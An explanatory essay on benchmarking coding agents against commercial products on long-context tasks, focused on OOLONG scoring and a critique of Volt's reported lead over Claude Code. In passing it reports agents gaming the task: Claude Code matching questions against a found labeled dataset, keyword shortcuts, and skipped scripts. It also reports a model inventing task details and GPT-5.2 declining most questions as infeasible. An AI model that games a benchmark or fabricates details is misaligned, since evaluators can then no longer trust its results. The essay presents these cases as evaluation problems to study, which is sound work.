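# Comparing coding agents with commercial products on long-context tasks, and weighing developers' own benchmark claims

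## What is being compared when a paper says its agent beats Claude Code?

A coding agent is a program in which a language model repeatedly reads and writes files and runs commands until it finishes a task. Anthropic sells one called Claude Code, and OpenAI distributes another called Codex. Both are made for writing software, but the same abilities let them work through texts too long for a model to read reliably in one go, such as a year of transcripts or thousands of customer messages. Researchers who propose new methods for such texts have therefore begun to compare their methods with these products, and some report better results.

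A language model on its own only turns text into more text. Everything else a coding agent does comes from the software around the model, called the harness (sometimes called a "scaffold"). The harness supplies the model's instructions and tools, selects the text it receives at each step, and determines when to stop. The base model is the model prompted directly, without a harness. A configuration is one model in one harness with one fixed group of settings. Every published score is for a particular configuration, even when the results table gives only a product's name.

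### One request through the loop

*Context Compaction Theory* (Tirmazi, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) follows Codex as it fixes a TypeError, a common Python error, in a file called main.py. The harness assembles a prompt from its standing instructions (several hundred lines in Codex's case), a description of each tool and the user's request, and sends it to the model. The model cannot open the file itself, so it outputs a tool call, a structured request for the harness to run a command that prints the file's contents. The harness runs the command, appends the output to the prompt and sends the whole prompt to the model again. On this second pass, the model locates the fault on line 42 and outputs a tool call that patches the file. On the third, it requests a test run.

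In *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, OpenAI engineer Bolin (2026) explains that the loop stops when the model's output contains only a message for the user and no further tool call. Bolin notes that one user request can set off hundreds of tool calls, and the prompt grows with each. Every model has a context window, the maximum number of tokens (words or pieces of words) that one call to the model can hold, counting both input and output.

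In the repair job, the long test output pushes the conversation past a threshold, so the harness has to compact it by replacing the older part with something shorter. Codex does this by having the model write a summary. Claude Code first tries steps that take less compute, such as compressing bulky tool outputs, and then summarizes if it still needs to. Whatever the summary omits is missing from all later prompts, though the harness may still have the full record on disk. If the summary keeps the decision about line 42 but omits the test failures, the agent may never fix the problems the tests found.

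Researchers disagree about how much compaction loses in practice. Tirmazi and colleagues placed 15,000 items in the context of Anthropic's compaction service, told it that later questions would only ask whether a given item was on the list, and found error rates afterwards close to random guessing. *You don't need long context* (2026) reports that frontier models lose little or no accuracy under frequent compaction across a broad range of long tasks. Both results can be true, because a summary can preserve the thread of a job without keeping the 15,000 separate entries that a counting task needs. Products can also change how they manage context while keeping the same name. In *GPT-6 Astra*, its September 2026 announcement of that model, OpenAI describes a new way for Codex to preserve and retrieve context when the window fills, which compaction previously handled.

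### Why long inputs are hard

The most obvious difficulty is that some test collections don't fit in the context window. The developer page for the same model, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, lists a window of 1,050,000 tokens, of which at most 922,000 can be input, and Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5* lists 1 million. Windows of that size can hold several long books, but the collections can run to hundreds of millions of tokens.

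Context offloading is one way around the limit. The harness stores the long input as a file or a program variable, and the prompt holds only the question and directions to the stored text. *Language Model Harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers* (Zhang, Chakraborty and Khattab, 2026) describes the model as seeing slices of the text as it requests them. Coding agents can work this way without modification because they already read files. Recursive language models, a research design, add code that calls the model again on each slice.

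Accuracy also falls well before the window is full, which researchers call context rot. In *General Decision Models* (2026), DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GLM-5.3 already lost accuracy as inputs grew from 4,000 to 16,000 tokens, and they made the least use of evidence in the middle of the text. The size of the drop depends on the task. *LEAPS* (2026) compared inputs of 8,000 and 128,000 tokens and found that recall of stated facts held roughly steady, while state tracking (following something that changes through the text) declined smoothly. The strongest models lose little accuracy on plain lookup. Willison's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026) cites OpenAI's own figures for a test with eight passages planted in a long text, which were 100% at 256,000 to 512,000 tokens and 96.3% at 512,000 to a million.

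So length alone is a poor measure of difficulty. Zhang, Kraska and Khattab (2025), in *Recursive Language Models*, sort long-context tasks by how the work grows with the input:

- **Finding one fact.** The amount to find stays constant however much text surrounds it.
- **Aggregating over every item.** Twice the entries means twice the work, as when counting the complaints in a pile of letters.
- **Comparing every pair of items.** The work grows with the square of the input. A thousand entries make 499,500 pairs.

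Their results for GPT-5 as a base model show how much this matters. It scored 44.0 out of 100 on a 131,000-token aggregation task, but only 0.1 on a pairwise task that used the same kind of data and was a quarter as long. Both inputs fit well within GPT-5's 272,000-token context window.

### The OOLONG benchmark

The aggregation task in that experiment comes from OOLONG, a benchmark that Bertsch, Pratapa and colleagues (2025) built at Carnegie Mellon University. One half uses real transcripts from a Dungeons & Dragons show, and the other is synthetic. Papers on long-context agents rely heavily on trec_coarse, a portion of the synthetic half.

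The trec_coarse dataset consists of short trivia questions, each labeled with one of six answer types: abbreviation, entity, description or abstract concept, human being, location, or numeric value. For example, a question about the highest waterfall in the United States is labeled "location", and one about a perfect score in fivepin bowling is labeled "numeric value". Bertsch and colleagues first discarded any entry that two modest models both got wrong, which removed 0.048% of the dataset. To build each test text, they chose a random mix of labels, sampled entries to match it, added a user ID and a date to each entry, and filled the text to about 95% of the target length, leaving out the labels. At an average of 39 tokens per entry, a text of 131,000 tokens holds roughly 3,000 entries.

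The system must answer simple-sounding questions, such as which label is most common, how many entries should have the label "location", which user has the most entries of one kind, and whether a label became more frequent after a certain date. Answering them requires working out the missing label of nearly every entry and then counting.

Each dataset has two texts at each length, with 25 questions per text, which gives the 50 tasks that papers usually report for trec_coarse at a single length. Fifty questions about two texts carry less independent information than fifty questions about fifty texts. The benchmark draws on ten datasets, and its makers set aside two for validation, one with two labels and one with six. Only trec_coarse has six labels, so it is a validation set, and the official test split consists of the eight datasets that were not set aside. A trec_coarse score and a score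 on all of synthetic OOLONG therefore come from different tests.

An answer that is a label, a date, a user or a comparison has to match exactly. A numeric answer can earn partial credit:

score = 0.75^k, where k is the absolute difference between the answer and the true count.

Suppose a text contains 412 entries of the type "location" and the agent answers 410. The error k is 2, so the answer scores 0.75 × 0.75 = 0.5625 out of 1. In a set of 50 questions, each is worth 2 points on the 0 to 100 scale, so this answer adds 1.125 points instead of 2. An answer that is off by five scores about 0.24 out of 1, and one that is off by ten scores about 0.06.

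The rule scores absolute error and ignores proportion. Answering 410 when the correct count is 412 scores 0.5625, and so does answering 2 when it is 4, though the first error is under half a percent and the second is 50 percent. In a text with 3,000 entries, answering 490 when the correct count is 500 scores almost nothing, even though most people would call that a good estimate. The "most common label" questions are easier, because a rough tally is enough if one label is clearly ahead.

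Base models get worse at this as texts get longer. On the synthetic half, GPT-5 fell from 85.56 at 8,000 tokens to 46.36 at 128,000, and Gemini 3 Pro fell from 90.94 to 62.42. When Bertsch and colleagues included the correct labels in the text, four models' scores rose by between 0.79 and 10.9 points, so labeling is not the main obstacle. Some points were lost on questions the models never answered. At 256,000 tokens, Gemini 2.5 Pro reached its output limit before giving an answer on 64% of the questions. GPT-5.2 attempted only 32% of the questions, apparently because it classed the rest as infeasible, and got about half of its attempts right.

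A harness that can run code can add up labels exactly and with very little computation. The benchmark's makers concede that a system could label the entries one at a time and then sum them, but they respond that people really do give a model one large document and ask about it. That is a fair defense of the benchmark as a test of base models. For a coding agent, though, the difficulty shifts from adding up the labels to assigning them, because no simple program can tell what kind of answer a trivia question calls for. The agent can have a model read every entry in small batches, or it can take a shortcut.

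*Coding Agents are Effective Long-Context Processors* (Cao, Yin and colleagues, 2026) includes a trace of the shortcut. Asked which user had the most contradictory sentence pairs among 1,772, the agent wrote a script that searched for words such as "not" and "never", looked at the output, and added more patterns. Two agents running the same model can get quite different scores on OOLONG just because one reads the entries and the other searches for keywords.

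### Three claims from one table

If a table shows a new agent scoring 74 on trec_coarse and Claude Code scoring 70, a reader could take it to support any of three claims, each of which needs a different experiment.

The first is a **product claim**, that the new agent as released does these tasks better than Claude Code as Anthropic distributes it. Testing it requires running both systems at their normal settings on the same tasks and reporting version numbers and dates. The models inside may differ, since buyers get the model and the agent together. Cao and colleagues ran something close to this test for Codex. They used version 0.46.0 with GPT-5 and the default instructions, and put the long text in a file. Codex scored 71.75 on a sample of 200 synthetic OOLONG questions, against 59.22 for GPT-5 reading the text through its context window in overlapping portions. That is decent evidence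 that Codex as shipped handled such texts better than its base model did, though it doesn't show which part of Codex made the difference.

A claim about a product also goes out of date quickly, because the product changes while its name stays the same. Cao and colleagues tested Claude Code with Sonnet 4.5. In their 2025 paper on recursive language models, Zhang and colleagues used Claude Code 2.0.0 with Opus 4.1. The fact that a system beat either one does not show that it would beat the Claude Code a customer would run today.

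A **design claim** is that some feature of the new agent, such as the way it manages context, causes the gain. Volt's developers want to make this kind of claim about their coding agent, which outscored Claude Code on OOLONG in their own test. Supporting it requires two runs with the same model and harness that differ only in that feature. A comparison with Claude Code can't isolate the feature, even if both agents use the same model, because their harnesses also differ in prompts, tools, compaction and stopping rules.

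In *Recursive Language Models Meet Uncertainty*, Alizadeh, Shojaee and colleagues at Apple (2026) tested recursive language models with and without the feature that gives them their name, the ability to call a model on pieces of the text. This is the right type of experiment for testing a design claim. With GPT-5, the feature raised the trec_coarse score from 50.5 to 53.0 but lowered the score on questions about code repositories from 65.2 to 59.5. With the open-weight model Qwen3-Coder, it raised the two scores by 6.6 and 6.0 points respectively. The trec_coarse gain with GPT-5 is barely more than one question out of fifty, which is too small to rely on. The results suggest that a design claim holds for the models and tasks on which someone has tested it, but perhaps not for others.

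The last is the **model claim**, that one language model is more capable than another. Both models have to be tested in the same harness, and preferably in several, because a harness may suit one model and hamper the other. The choice of harness can change a model's score greatly. Willison reports that on ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive puzzles, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in the benchmark's default harness and 99.9% in one built by OpenAI, which retained the model's reasoning between requests and compacted long conversations. The higher score also cost less to obtain, $19,000 against $26,000. If a table had listed those two scores under different model names, most readers would have concluded that one model was far better than the other.

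## Why do papers use commercial coding agents as baselines, and how do they justify the choice?

How impressive a new method looks depends largely on the strength of its baselines, the systems it is compared with. Zhang and colleagues tested recursive language models against several baselines. With GPT-5, their method beat CodeAct, an agent that can run code but takes the whole text in its prompt, by a median of 130% across four long-context tasks. It beat Claude Code by a median of 13%.

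The 13% is the more useful number for someone with many documents to process, because that person could install Claude Code today. This is the basic reason to use a production baseline, a coding agent sold or distributed for real use that a paper tries to outperform.

### From weak baselines to "just Claude Code"

Weak baselines had misled computer scientists before. *Are We Really Making Much Progress?* (Ferrari Dacrema, Cremonesi and Jannach, 2019) examined 18 neural-network methods for recommending films, products and the like, all from leading conferences. Only seven could be reproduced with reasonable effort. Simple techniques, such as recommending whatever similar users had chosen, often outperformed six of those. The seventh beat the simple techniques but did not consistently beat a well-tuned linear model. Some of the field's apparent progress had come from comparing new methods with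 poorly tuned old ones.

*AI Agents That Matter* (Kapoor, Stroebl et al., 2024) compared elaborate language-model agents with simple methods on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems. One such method was to call the model again whenever its program failed the example tests. The simple methods were about as accurate as the agents, some of which cost far more to run.

In both cases, researchers would have had to think of the strong baseline and tune it themselves. For long-context work in 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI have built strong candidates that anyone can download, but these are harder to measure. In *Language Models will be Scaffolds*, Zhang (2026) asks how anyone could compare harnesses such as Claude Code and Codex with anything other than "vibes". Zhang, who led the work on recursive language models, thinks the field is unprepared for this question because it focused on raw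 model capability.

Critics of recursive methods gave papers another reason to compare against commercial coding agents. Many coding agents can launch subagents, each handling part of a job, and skeptics think this looks much like what a recursive language model does. *RLM Implementations vs llm-do* grants that it is efficient to make such calls from code and combine the results there, but argues that none of the ingredients are new, since Cursor, Claude Code and Devin already launch subagents. *LCM* (Ehrlich and Blackman, 2026), the paper on Volt, quotes the complaint that recursive context management is "just Claude Code" and offers its own test against Claude Code as a rebuttal.

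Zhang and colleagues reply that an agent that delegates in the usual way has to write out each subtask in its own output, so it can hand off only a few, while a recursive language model can write a loop that makes thousands of calls. This difference should matter most when the task is to compare every pair of entries. On that task, the recursive model scored 58.0 with GPT-5 as its main model, while OpenCode, an open-source coding agent that accepts models from many makers, scored 4.8 with GPT-5.

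That difference is large, but the products have since become more like the research systems. *Recursive Agent Harnesses* (Lumer and Paul, 2026) reports that Anthropic's "dynamic workflows" let a coding agent write a script that launches subagents in bulk. Beating the 2025 version of Claude Code therefore doesn't settle whether recursive methods are "just" what Claude Code does today.

### A commercial agent as the proposed method

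The best evidence that commercial coding agents are hard baselines to beat comes from a paper that used them as its own method. Cao and colleagues at Duke University stored the texts as files and gave Codex 200 questions from each of five benchmarks. Two were the synthetic and transcript halves of OOLONG. The others were BrowseComp-Plus, whose questions require linking several facts across 100,000 web documents; LongBench-v2, which has multiple-choice questions about long documents and code; and Natural Questions, whose answers are short facts from Wikipedia.

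| Benchmark | Input size (tokens) | GPT-5 as base model | Recursive language model | Best published | Codex with GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp-Plus | 750 million | 20.00 | not run | 80.00 | 88.50 |
| OOLONG, synthetic | 536,000 | 59.22 | 64.38 | 64.38 | 71.75 |
| OOLONG, transcripts | 385,000 | 22.45 | 23.07 | 24.09 | 33.73 |
| LongBench-v2 | 188,000 | 61.00 | 54.00 | 63.30 | 61.50 |
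| Natural Questions | 3 trillion | 27.00 | 55.33 | 50.90 | 56.00 |

Codex beat the best published score on four of the five benchmarks. Claude Code with Sonnet 4.5 and a keyword search tool scored even higher than Codex on the OOLONG transcripts, at 37.46. The paper's headline improvement of 17.3% is the mean relative gain using the better agent on each benchmark. Codex alone, as in the table, averages a 13.9% gain.

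Some of the comparison scores are less reliable than they look. The published results for BrowseComp-Plus, LongBench-v2 and Natural Questions cover the full question sets, while Codex answered only a sample of each. On synthetic OOLONG, the "best published" score comes from the team's own run of a recursive language model, because the original paper had tested only the trec_coarse portion. The two largest collections were too big for GPT-5, so it received a random 100,000 tokens of documents from each. Cao and colleagues think it got some of those questions right because the answers were in its training data, a problem known as contamination. The figure of 3 trillion tokens for Wikipedia is probably a mistake, since the English edition contains only a few billion words.

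Later papers mostly quote the synthetic OOLONG row, which has the advantage that the team ran all three systems on the same sample. Codex was also the cheapest there, at $0.19 per question, against $0.92 for the recursive language model and $1.42 for GPT-5 reading the text directly. A new method that beats the base model but scores lower and costs more than Codex would have little practical use on this task, and readers couldn't tell this from a paper without a production baseline.

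Cao and colleagues attribute the results to models' skill with command-line tools and familiarity with folders of files, both learned from training on code. To test the effect of familiarity with folders, they gave Codex 100 BrowseComp-Plus questions with the documents stored either as separate files or as one large file. Codex scored 89.0 with separate files and 83.0 with one. With separate files, it also ran fewer searches and pulled out specific ranges of lines about seven times as often. When it had a keyword search tool, though, it scored 82.0 with either layout.

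Surprisingly, adding a search tool lowered the agent's score on the full BrowseComp-Plus sample, from 88.5 to 78.5 with keyword search and to 84.0 with a tool that matches by meaning. The agent ran fewer searches of its own when it had either tool, so it may have relied on a ranking that sometimes missed the right document. On LongBench-v2, the agent used its tools relatively little and scored within half a point of the base model. These results fit the idea that the gains come from what the agent does with files. But none of these experiments varied the model's training, so the claim that the skill comes from code repositories is still only a plausible guess.

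### What papers mean by "Codex" or "Claude Code"

Running the product as shipped, as Cao and colleagues did with Codex, can support a product claim but not a design claim.

The commercial product may also not be the strongest baseline available. *LOCA-bench* (Zeng, Huang and He, 2026) tested agents on office tasks, such as collecting exam dates from a course website and a mailbox into a spreadsheet. With about 128,000 tokens of material, Claude Opus 4.5 completed 34.0% of the tasks in a plain loop of model and tool calls, and 26.7% in Anthropic's Claude Agent framework. The run records show a problem that may explain the lower score. On some tasks, the model launched many subagents without giving them the tools they needed, used up much of its context, and invented some of the quiz and assignment details. The gap is only five or six tasks out of 75, which is weak evidence that the framework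 is worse but still a good reason to run a plain loop alongside the product.

Some studies test each model in its own maker's harness. In *The Last Mile of Coding Agents for Long-Document Tasks*, Lin, Low and colleagues (2026) had agents turn clinical trial protocols (median length 122 pages) into structured data. OpenAI's models ran in Codex, Anthropic's in Claude Code, Kimi K3 in Kimi Code and DeepSeek-V4-Flash in DeepSeek's harness. The exception was Qwen3.8-27B, which ran in Pi, a harness from another company. The results can help a buyer choose, because seven of the nine agents scored between 86.4 and 87.8 at extracting the rules for who may join a trial, while their cost per run ranged from $0.40 to $1.35.

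The same study is much less informative about why the products scored as they did. On tables of scheduled visits, GPT-6 Astra in Codex scored 86.8 and Opus 5 in Claude Code scored 86.0, but one model could be better and have a worse harness, which would also produce similar scores. Comparing models within a single harness is safer. Opus 4.6, also in Claude Code, scored 54.7 on those tables, so most of the 31-point gap between it and Opus 5 probably comes from the models.

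A minimal coding agent is a better control for testing a design. In *PRO-LONG*, Fox, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents play long games better when the harness saves every observation, action and outcome to a log that the agent can search with code. Their baseline was the same basic agent without the log. GPT models ran in Codex, Claude models in Claude Code, and Kimi K3 in Mini SWE Agent, a harness of about 200 lines. With GPT-5.5 in Codex, the log raised the average score on the ARC-AGI-3 puzzles from 24.0 to 41.2. Both systems in that comparison use the commercial product, and the log is the main difference between them.

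Fox and colleagues justify this baseline by pointing out that it is stronger than the benchmarks' usual agents, which see only a short stretch of recent history and have no coding tools. But other systems were stronger still. WorldModeler, a harness built for these puzzles, scored 45.1 with the same model. With the log, the team's system scored 17 points above its chosen baseline but 4 below WorldModeler. The team reports both comparisons and adds that its system used 5.8 times fewer tokens than WorldModeler.

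Other papers copy only one mechanism from a product. *Context Language Models* (Shao, Shen and colleagues, 2026) lets a model edit its own context as if it were a file, and compares this with "Codex-style summarization". Both methods ran on the same simple harness with Qwen3.6-27B and a limit of 32,000 tokens. Editing scored 59.4% on BrowseComp-Plus, and summarization about 53%. Because the model and harness were the same, this is decent evidence for the editing design, but it does not show that the new system beats Codex. Codex has its own tools and normally runs OpenAI's models, and in the experiments by Fox and colleagues it waited by default until 244,000 tokens before summarizing.

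A copy can also perform worse than the original. Zeng and colleagues built their own version of a feature that lets the model call tools from inside a program, so that only the final result enters the model's context. Their version raised Opus 4.5's score on their office tasks from 34.0 to 40.0, while Anthropic's raised it to 49.3. The copy produced less than half the gain, perhaps because the original fits more closely with how Anthropic trained the model. Training also mattered in experiments by Shao and colleagues. With the smaller Qwen3.5-9B, summarization initially scored about six points higher than editing on BrowseComp-Plus, but editing led by 0.4 points after the team trained the model on each method.

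The cheapest way to get a baseline is to reuse a published score, as Lumer and Paul did when they took their Codex score of 71.75 from Cao and colleagues. This lets small teams compare their work with expensive systems. But without the answers to individual questions, they can't see where the two systems disagreed, and any difference in how the two teams ran their tests affects the comparison.

### Objections to commercial baselines

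Claude Code is closed source, so researchers whose system outperforms it may not know how the system they outperformed works. This hardly matters for a claim to outperform the product, since users can't see the code either. Researchers can also learn a good deal from an agent's recorded commands, which is how Cao and colleagues discovered that Codex was matching keywords. Open code helps but can still leave parts of an agent hidden. Codex's code is public, but a commenter in a forum thread on *Recursive Language Models* notes that OpenAI's compaction service returns encrypted items that outsiders can't read.

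Frequent releases are also a problem. Cao and colleagues tested Codex 0.46.0, while Shao and colleagues cite version 0.146.0 as of late July 2026. If a paper records the version it tested, readers can at least still interpret an old result.

Products can also tie researchers to one company's models. Zhang and colleagues ran their own method on GPT-5 but paired Claude Code with Opus 4.1, reasoning that Anthropic designed the product around its own models. To keep the comparison roughly even, they chose a version of Claude Code from about the time of GPT-5's release. They also included OpenCode, which could run GPT-5. On a version of BrowseComp-Plus with 1,000 documents per question, OpenCode scored 94.0, against 92.0 for the best recursive setting. An open agent avoids both the secrecy of commercial products and the tie to one company's models, but beating OpenCode doesn't show that a method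 would beat Claude Code.

The hardest objection to answer is that companies tune these products for software work, not for counting trivia questions, a mismatch Cao and colleagues acknowledge. One reply is that people already use coding agents on documents, so a test on documents reflects real use. This reply justifies testing the product, but the instructions can still bias the comparison.

For synthetic OOLONG, Cao and colleagues told Codex that it should answer from the file, that the file began with a description, and that it would have to work out the labels itself. They kept the prompt short so that the agent could choose its own approach. Recursive language models get more help. Zhang and colleagues found that worked examples in the system prompt greatly improved their method's OOLONG results, even when the examples were unrelated to the task.

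Ferrari Dacrema and colleagues found the same problem in recommender systems, though there it involved numerical settings rather than prompts. The researchers refine the instructions for their own method but run the competitor on its defaults. The default run is still worth reporting because many users will never write a more elaborate prompt. In a second run, the researchers could tell Codex to read every entry in small batches instead of searching for keywords. If that closed most of the gap, users could get most of the new method's advantage by adding one sentence to their prompt.

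## Does the Volt result show that its design beats Claude Code?

In a February 2026 paper, Ehrlich and Blackman of Voltropy report that their company's coding agent, Volt, averaged 74.8 on trec_coarse and Claude Code 70.3, with both running Anthropic's Opus 4.6. They conclude that Volt won because its architecture is "fundamentally more powerful". The scores are reasonable evidence that Volt did somewhat better than one early version of Claude Code at one kind of task. They are much weaker evidence that the architecture was the reason, because the two agents differ in many ways and the test didn't vary any of them separately.

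### How Volt handles a long job

The paper's title, *LCM*, is short for Lossless Context Management, the name for two mechanisms that Voltropy added to a coding agent. One of them keeps a long conversation usable after compaction. Volt saves every user message, model reply and tool result word for word in a database. The model sees a smaller version, made up of recent messages and summaries of older ones, which Volt maintains like this:

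1. When the conversation passes a soft limit, Volt has a model summarize the oldest messages in the background, which takes about 25 seconds.
2. Between two turns, Volt replaces those messages with the summary and adds the ID numbers of the originals.
3. As summaries pile up, Volt condenses several of them into a broader one. This produces a graph with the original messages at the bottom and increasingly general summaries above them.
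4. If the conversation reaches a hard limit before the background work finishes, Volt pauses to compact it.

Models sometimes write summaries longer than the original text. When that happens, Volt prompts for bullet points at half the target length. If that also fails, it cuts the text to 512 tokens without using a model.

The ID numbers make the system "lossless". In the main.py repair job, a summary that left out the test failures would still point to the messages containing them. The main agent can search the stored messages, but it can't expand a summary itself because, as Clint Ehrlich explained in a Hacker News thread about the paper, that would refill the context window. Instead, the agent starts a copy of itself, which reads the originals and returns only what the main agent needs. The system still depends on the model looking up the originals when it needs them, and Ehrlich and Blackman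 say they can't guarantee that it will.

The other mechanism, LLM-Map, is for jobs that repeat one step over many items. To count the "location" entries in a trec_coarse text, the main model would write a script that puts each entry on its own line in a file. It would then call LLM-Map once with the file, an instruction to choose one of the six labels, and a schema (the required format for each answer). Volt sends each entry to a model in a separate call, 16 at a time by default, checks the replies against the schema, and retries any that don't fit. The labels go into another file, and the main model writes a short script to count them. The thousands of entries never enter the main model's context. A related tool, Agentic-Map, gives each item to a subagent that can read files and run code.

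In a recursive language model, the model writes this kind of loop itself. Ehrlich and Blackman worry that it will write a good loop on one run and a poor one on the next, so Volt's own code runs the loop.

### The scores

Ehrlich and Blackman tested both agents on texts of 8,000 to a million tokens. They gave both agents access to Haiku 4.5, a smaller Anthropic model, for bulk work such as labeling entries. Both agents used the same models, which rules out the most obvious alternative explanation for a difference in results, that one agent had a better model.

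They report the results at each length as gains over Opus 4.6 working without a harness:

| Text length (tokens) | Volt's gain | Claude Code's gain | Volt's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 11.2 | 13.1 | −1.9 |
| 16,000 | 25.0 | 26.3 | −1.3 |
| 256,000 | 18.5 | 8.5 | 10.0 |
| 512,000 | 42.4 | 29.8 | 12.6 |
| 1 million | 51.3 | 47.0 | 4.3 |
| Average over all lengths | 29.2 | 24.7 | 4.5 |

Subtracting either agent's average gain from its average score gives about 45.6 for Opus 4.6 alone. Both agents therefore improved on the base model by far more than they differed from each other.

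Volt also led at the three lengths between 16,000 and 256,000 tokens, by about four points on average if all eight lengths count equally toward the overall average. Its lead grew to more than ten points at 256,000 and 512,000 tokens, then fell to around four at a million. Ehrlich and Blackman attribute the lead to Claude Code's context filling up, which should hurt it most on the longest texts, so the smaller lead at a million doesn't fit that explanation well. It could be chance, since they give neither the number of tasks nor any margins of error, and a few answers can move the score at a single length by several points.

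Volt's 51-point gain at a million tokens also depends heavily on the base model's low score. Opus 4.6 alone scored below 20 at that length, so Volt must have scored below about 71, slightly under its own average.

### The excluded tasks

The averages of 74.8 and 70.3 leave out some of the tasks. When they read the agents' reasoning, Ehrlich and Blackman found that Opus 4.6 sometimes recognized the dataset and gave the right answer without doing the counting. They excluded every task where they saw this, and printed the original scores in an appendix:

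| Tasks counted | Claude Code | Volt | Volt's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 72.0 | 74.3 | 2.3 |
| After exclusions | 70.3 | 74.8 | 4.5 |

Nearly half of the published lead therefore comes from the choice of which tasks to count.

Some exclusion was justified, because a score doesn't measure how well an agent reads 3,000 entries if the agent got the labels from elsewhere. But the one example in the paper doesn't look like recall from memory. In a 131,000-token task, Opus 4.6 running in Claude Code wrote that "All 3,182 questions matched perfectly against the labeled dataset". More likely, the agent downloaded or found a labeled copy of the dataset and used a script to compare the questions with it.

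This matters because testers can't remove a memory from a model, but they can cut off an agent's internet access and rerun the task. Ehrlich and Blackman don't mention trying this. *Agent in a Bottle* (2026), a benchmark in which agents build their own solutions to large workloads, blocked web addresses that exposed the test labels or models trained on them. A separate agent then checked the reasoning and tool calls from all 60 runs for leaked labels, using the same written instructions each time.

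Excluding tasks after the runs can bias a comparison even when the testers mean well. Suppose two equally good agents each average 90 on 30 easy questions and 50 on 20 hard ones, for an overall average of 74. One of them looks up the labels for ten of the easy questions, and the testers remove those ten from its average alone. Its average now covers 20 easy questions and 20 hard ones, so it falls to 70, four points below the other agent's.

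Removing the same ten questions from both averages would prevent this. Ehrlich and Blackman don't say whether they did so, but they seem to have, because Volt's average went up after the exclusions. If they had removed only Volt's own looked-up answers, which were presumably almost all correct, its average should have gone down.

On that assumption, we can make a rough estimate of how many tasks they removed. Suppose every task counts equally and Claude Code scored 100 on each excluded task. If f is the fraction excluded, then

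72.0 = 100f + 70.3(1 − f), so f = 1.7 / 29.7 ≈ 0.057.

That is about 6% of the tasks. By the same calculation, Volt averaged about 66 on those tasks, well below its usual score. If Claude Code had also scored 66 on them without the labels, Volt would lead by about 4.2 points over the full set. If Claude Code had done better than that, the lead would be smaller, but no smaller than the original 2.3 points unless finding the labels had somehow hurt Claude Code. The exclusions probably exaggerate Volt's lead somewhat, but Volt would still be ahead without them.

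This reasoning fails if Volt also benefited from contamination that nobody noticed, which is quite possible. LLM-Map sends each trivia question to a separate model call that returns a label. If Haiku 4.5 had memorized some of those labels in training, the main agent's reasoning would not show it. Ehrlich and Blackman argue that LLM-Map partly protects Volt because it pushes the model to classify each entry even when it recognizes the dataset. This plausibly protects against looking up the whole dataset, but not against remembering individual questions.

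Volt's developers also had to judge which traces showed memorization, but they give no written rule for doing so and don't report how many tasks they excluded. Someone who didn't know which agent had produced each trace could have made those judgments more credibly.

The exclusions could not cover Opus 4.6 on its own, because its outputs lacked the reasoning traces needed to spot the problem. Ehrlich and Blackman respond that any contamination in this baseline affects both agents' gains equally. They are right about Volt's lead, since the baseline cancels out when one gain is subtracted from the other. But contamination could still distort the gains themselves, because 29.2 and 24.7 compare agents whose suspect answers were removed with a base model whose suspect answers were left in.

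### What part of Volt produced the lead?

Voltropy built Volt as a fork, or modified copy, of OpenCode, so Volt inherited OpenCode's tools and much of its behavior. But the paper contains no score for unmodified OpenCode running Opus 4.6. If OpenCode had scored 74 by itself, Voltropy's additions would have contributed almost nothing.

That is plausible, because OpenCode slightly outscored recursive language models on the web-document test that Zhang and colleagues ran, although it did very badly at comparing pairs of entries. Without the score for unmodified OpenCode, we can't tell how much of the 4.5 points comes from Voltropy's design and how much from differences that already existed between OpenCode and Claude Code.

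The test doesn't separate the effects of Voltropy's own additions either. Ehrlich and Blackman credit LLM-Map for the results on longer texts, and they are probably right. Each OOLONG task is one question about one text, so the summary graph, which gives the paper its title, has little old conversation to preserve and may have had almost no effect on the score.

Some of Volt's advantage may have come from a third feature. By default, Volt keeps any file longer than 25,000 tokens out of the model's context and shows the model a short description instead. Volt first pulled ahead at 32,000 tokens, the first tested length above that limit. Simply being unable to read the whole file at once would push the model toward labeling the entries separately.

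A few more runs on Opus 4.6 would have helped a great deal:

- **Plain OpenCode** would show what Volt started with.
- **OpenCode with LLM-Map alone** would show what the loop over separate items adds.
- **OpenCode with the memory system alone** would show whether the summary graph and file handling help on this benchmark.

Even with those runs, "more powerful" would be an odd description of LLM-Map, which applies one instruction to every item in a list. A program that an agent writes for itself can do that and many other things. Ehrlich and Blackman say they gave up flexibility for reliability, and they compare their design to the shift from the "goto" statement, which lets a program jump anywhere in its code, to more restricted structures such as loops.

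The case for Volt's design depends on Volt being more reliable, which is a sensible hypothesis. Testing it would require running the same tasks several times and checking whether agents that write their own loops vary more. Testing a recursive language model on Opus 4.6 would also help, since the paper claims to improve on that design. The paper reports neither experiment. Its conclusion also mentions cost advantages, but it gives no costs. A million-token text has roughly 24,000 entries, so labeling each one in its own call could be expensive even with a small model.

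Results from Lumer and Paul suggest that a loop written by the model can work well. Their agent writes a script that starts subagents in parallel, each with its own tools and context window, to handle one entry or a group of entries. With GPT-5, it scored 81.36 on 199 synthetic OOLONG questions, almost ten points above Codex's published score. These scores can't be compared with Volt's because the models and questions were different. But they make it plausible that having a model read every entry matters most, whether the model or the harness runs the loop.

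Lumer and Paul also saw the agent skip the script and answer directly on a few questions, mostly about longer texts. This is the kind of failure that worries Ehrlich and Blackman. It is unclear how often it happened, because Lumer and Paul write elsewhere in their paper that every run produced a script.

The choice of task further limits the conclusion. The test used only trec_coarse, the kind of work LLM-Map was built for, and did not include long programming sessions, where the summary graph should help most. The result therefore gives limited support to Clint Ehrlich's claim in the Hacker News thread that the win over Claude Code was a strong signal that "something fundamentally new is happening". One commenter there thought that saving old messages and making them searchable was common sense, and had already built something similar. The approach might still work better than Claude Code's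 even if it isn't new, but OOLONG is a poor test of that.

### The version of Claude Code

Ehrlich and Blackman report testing Claude Code 2.1.4, which Anthropic's *Changelog* (2026) dates to January 11. Opus 4.6 became available in Claude Code with version 2.1.32, on February 5. If the paper's version number is right, the test ran Opus 4.6 in a harness released 25 days before Anthropic announced support for that model.

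The test may still have run, since an older harness can often call a newer model by name. "2.1.4" could also be a typo for 2.1.42, but that version came out on February 13, the day before the paper's date, which would have left very little time for the experiments.

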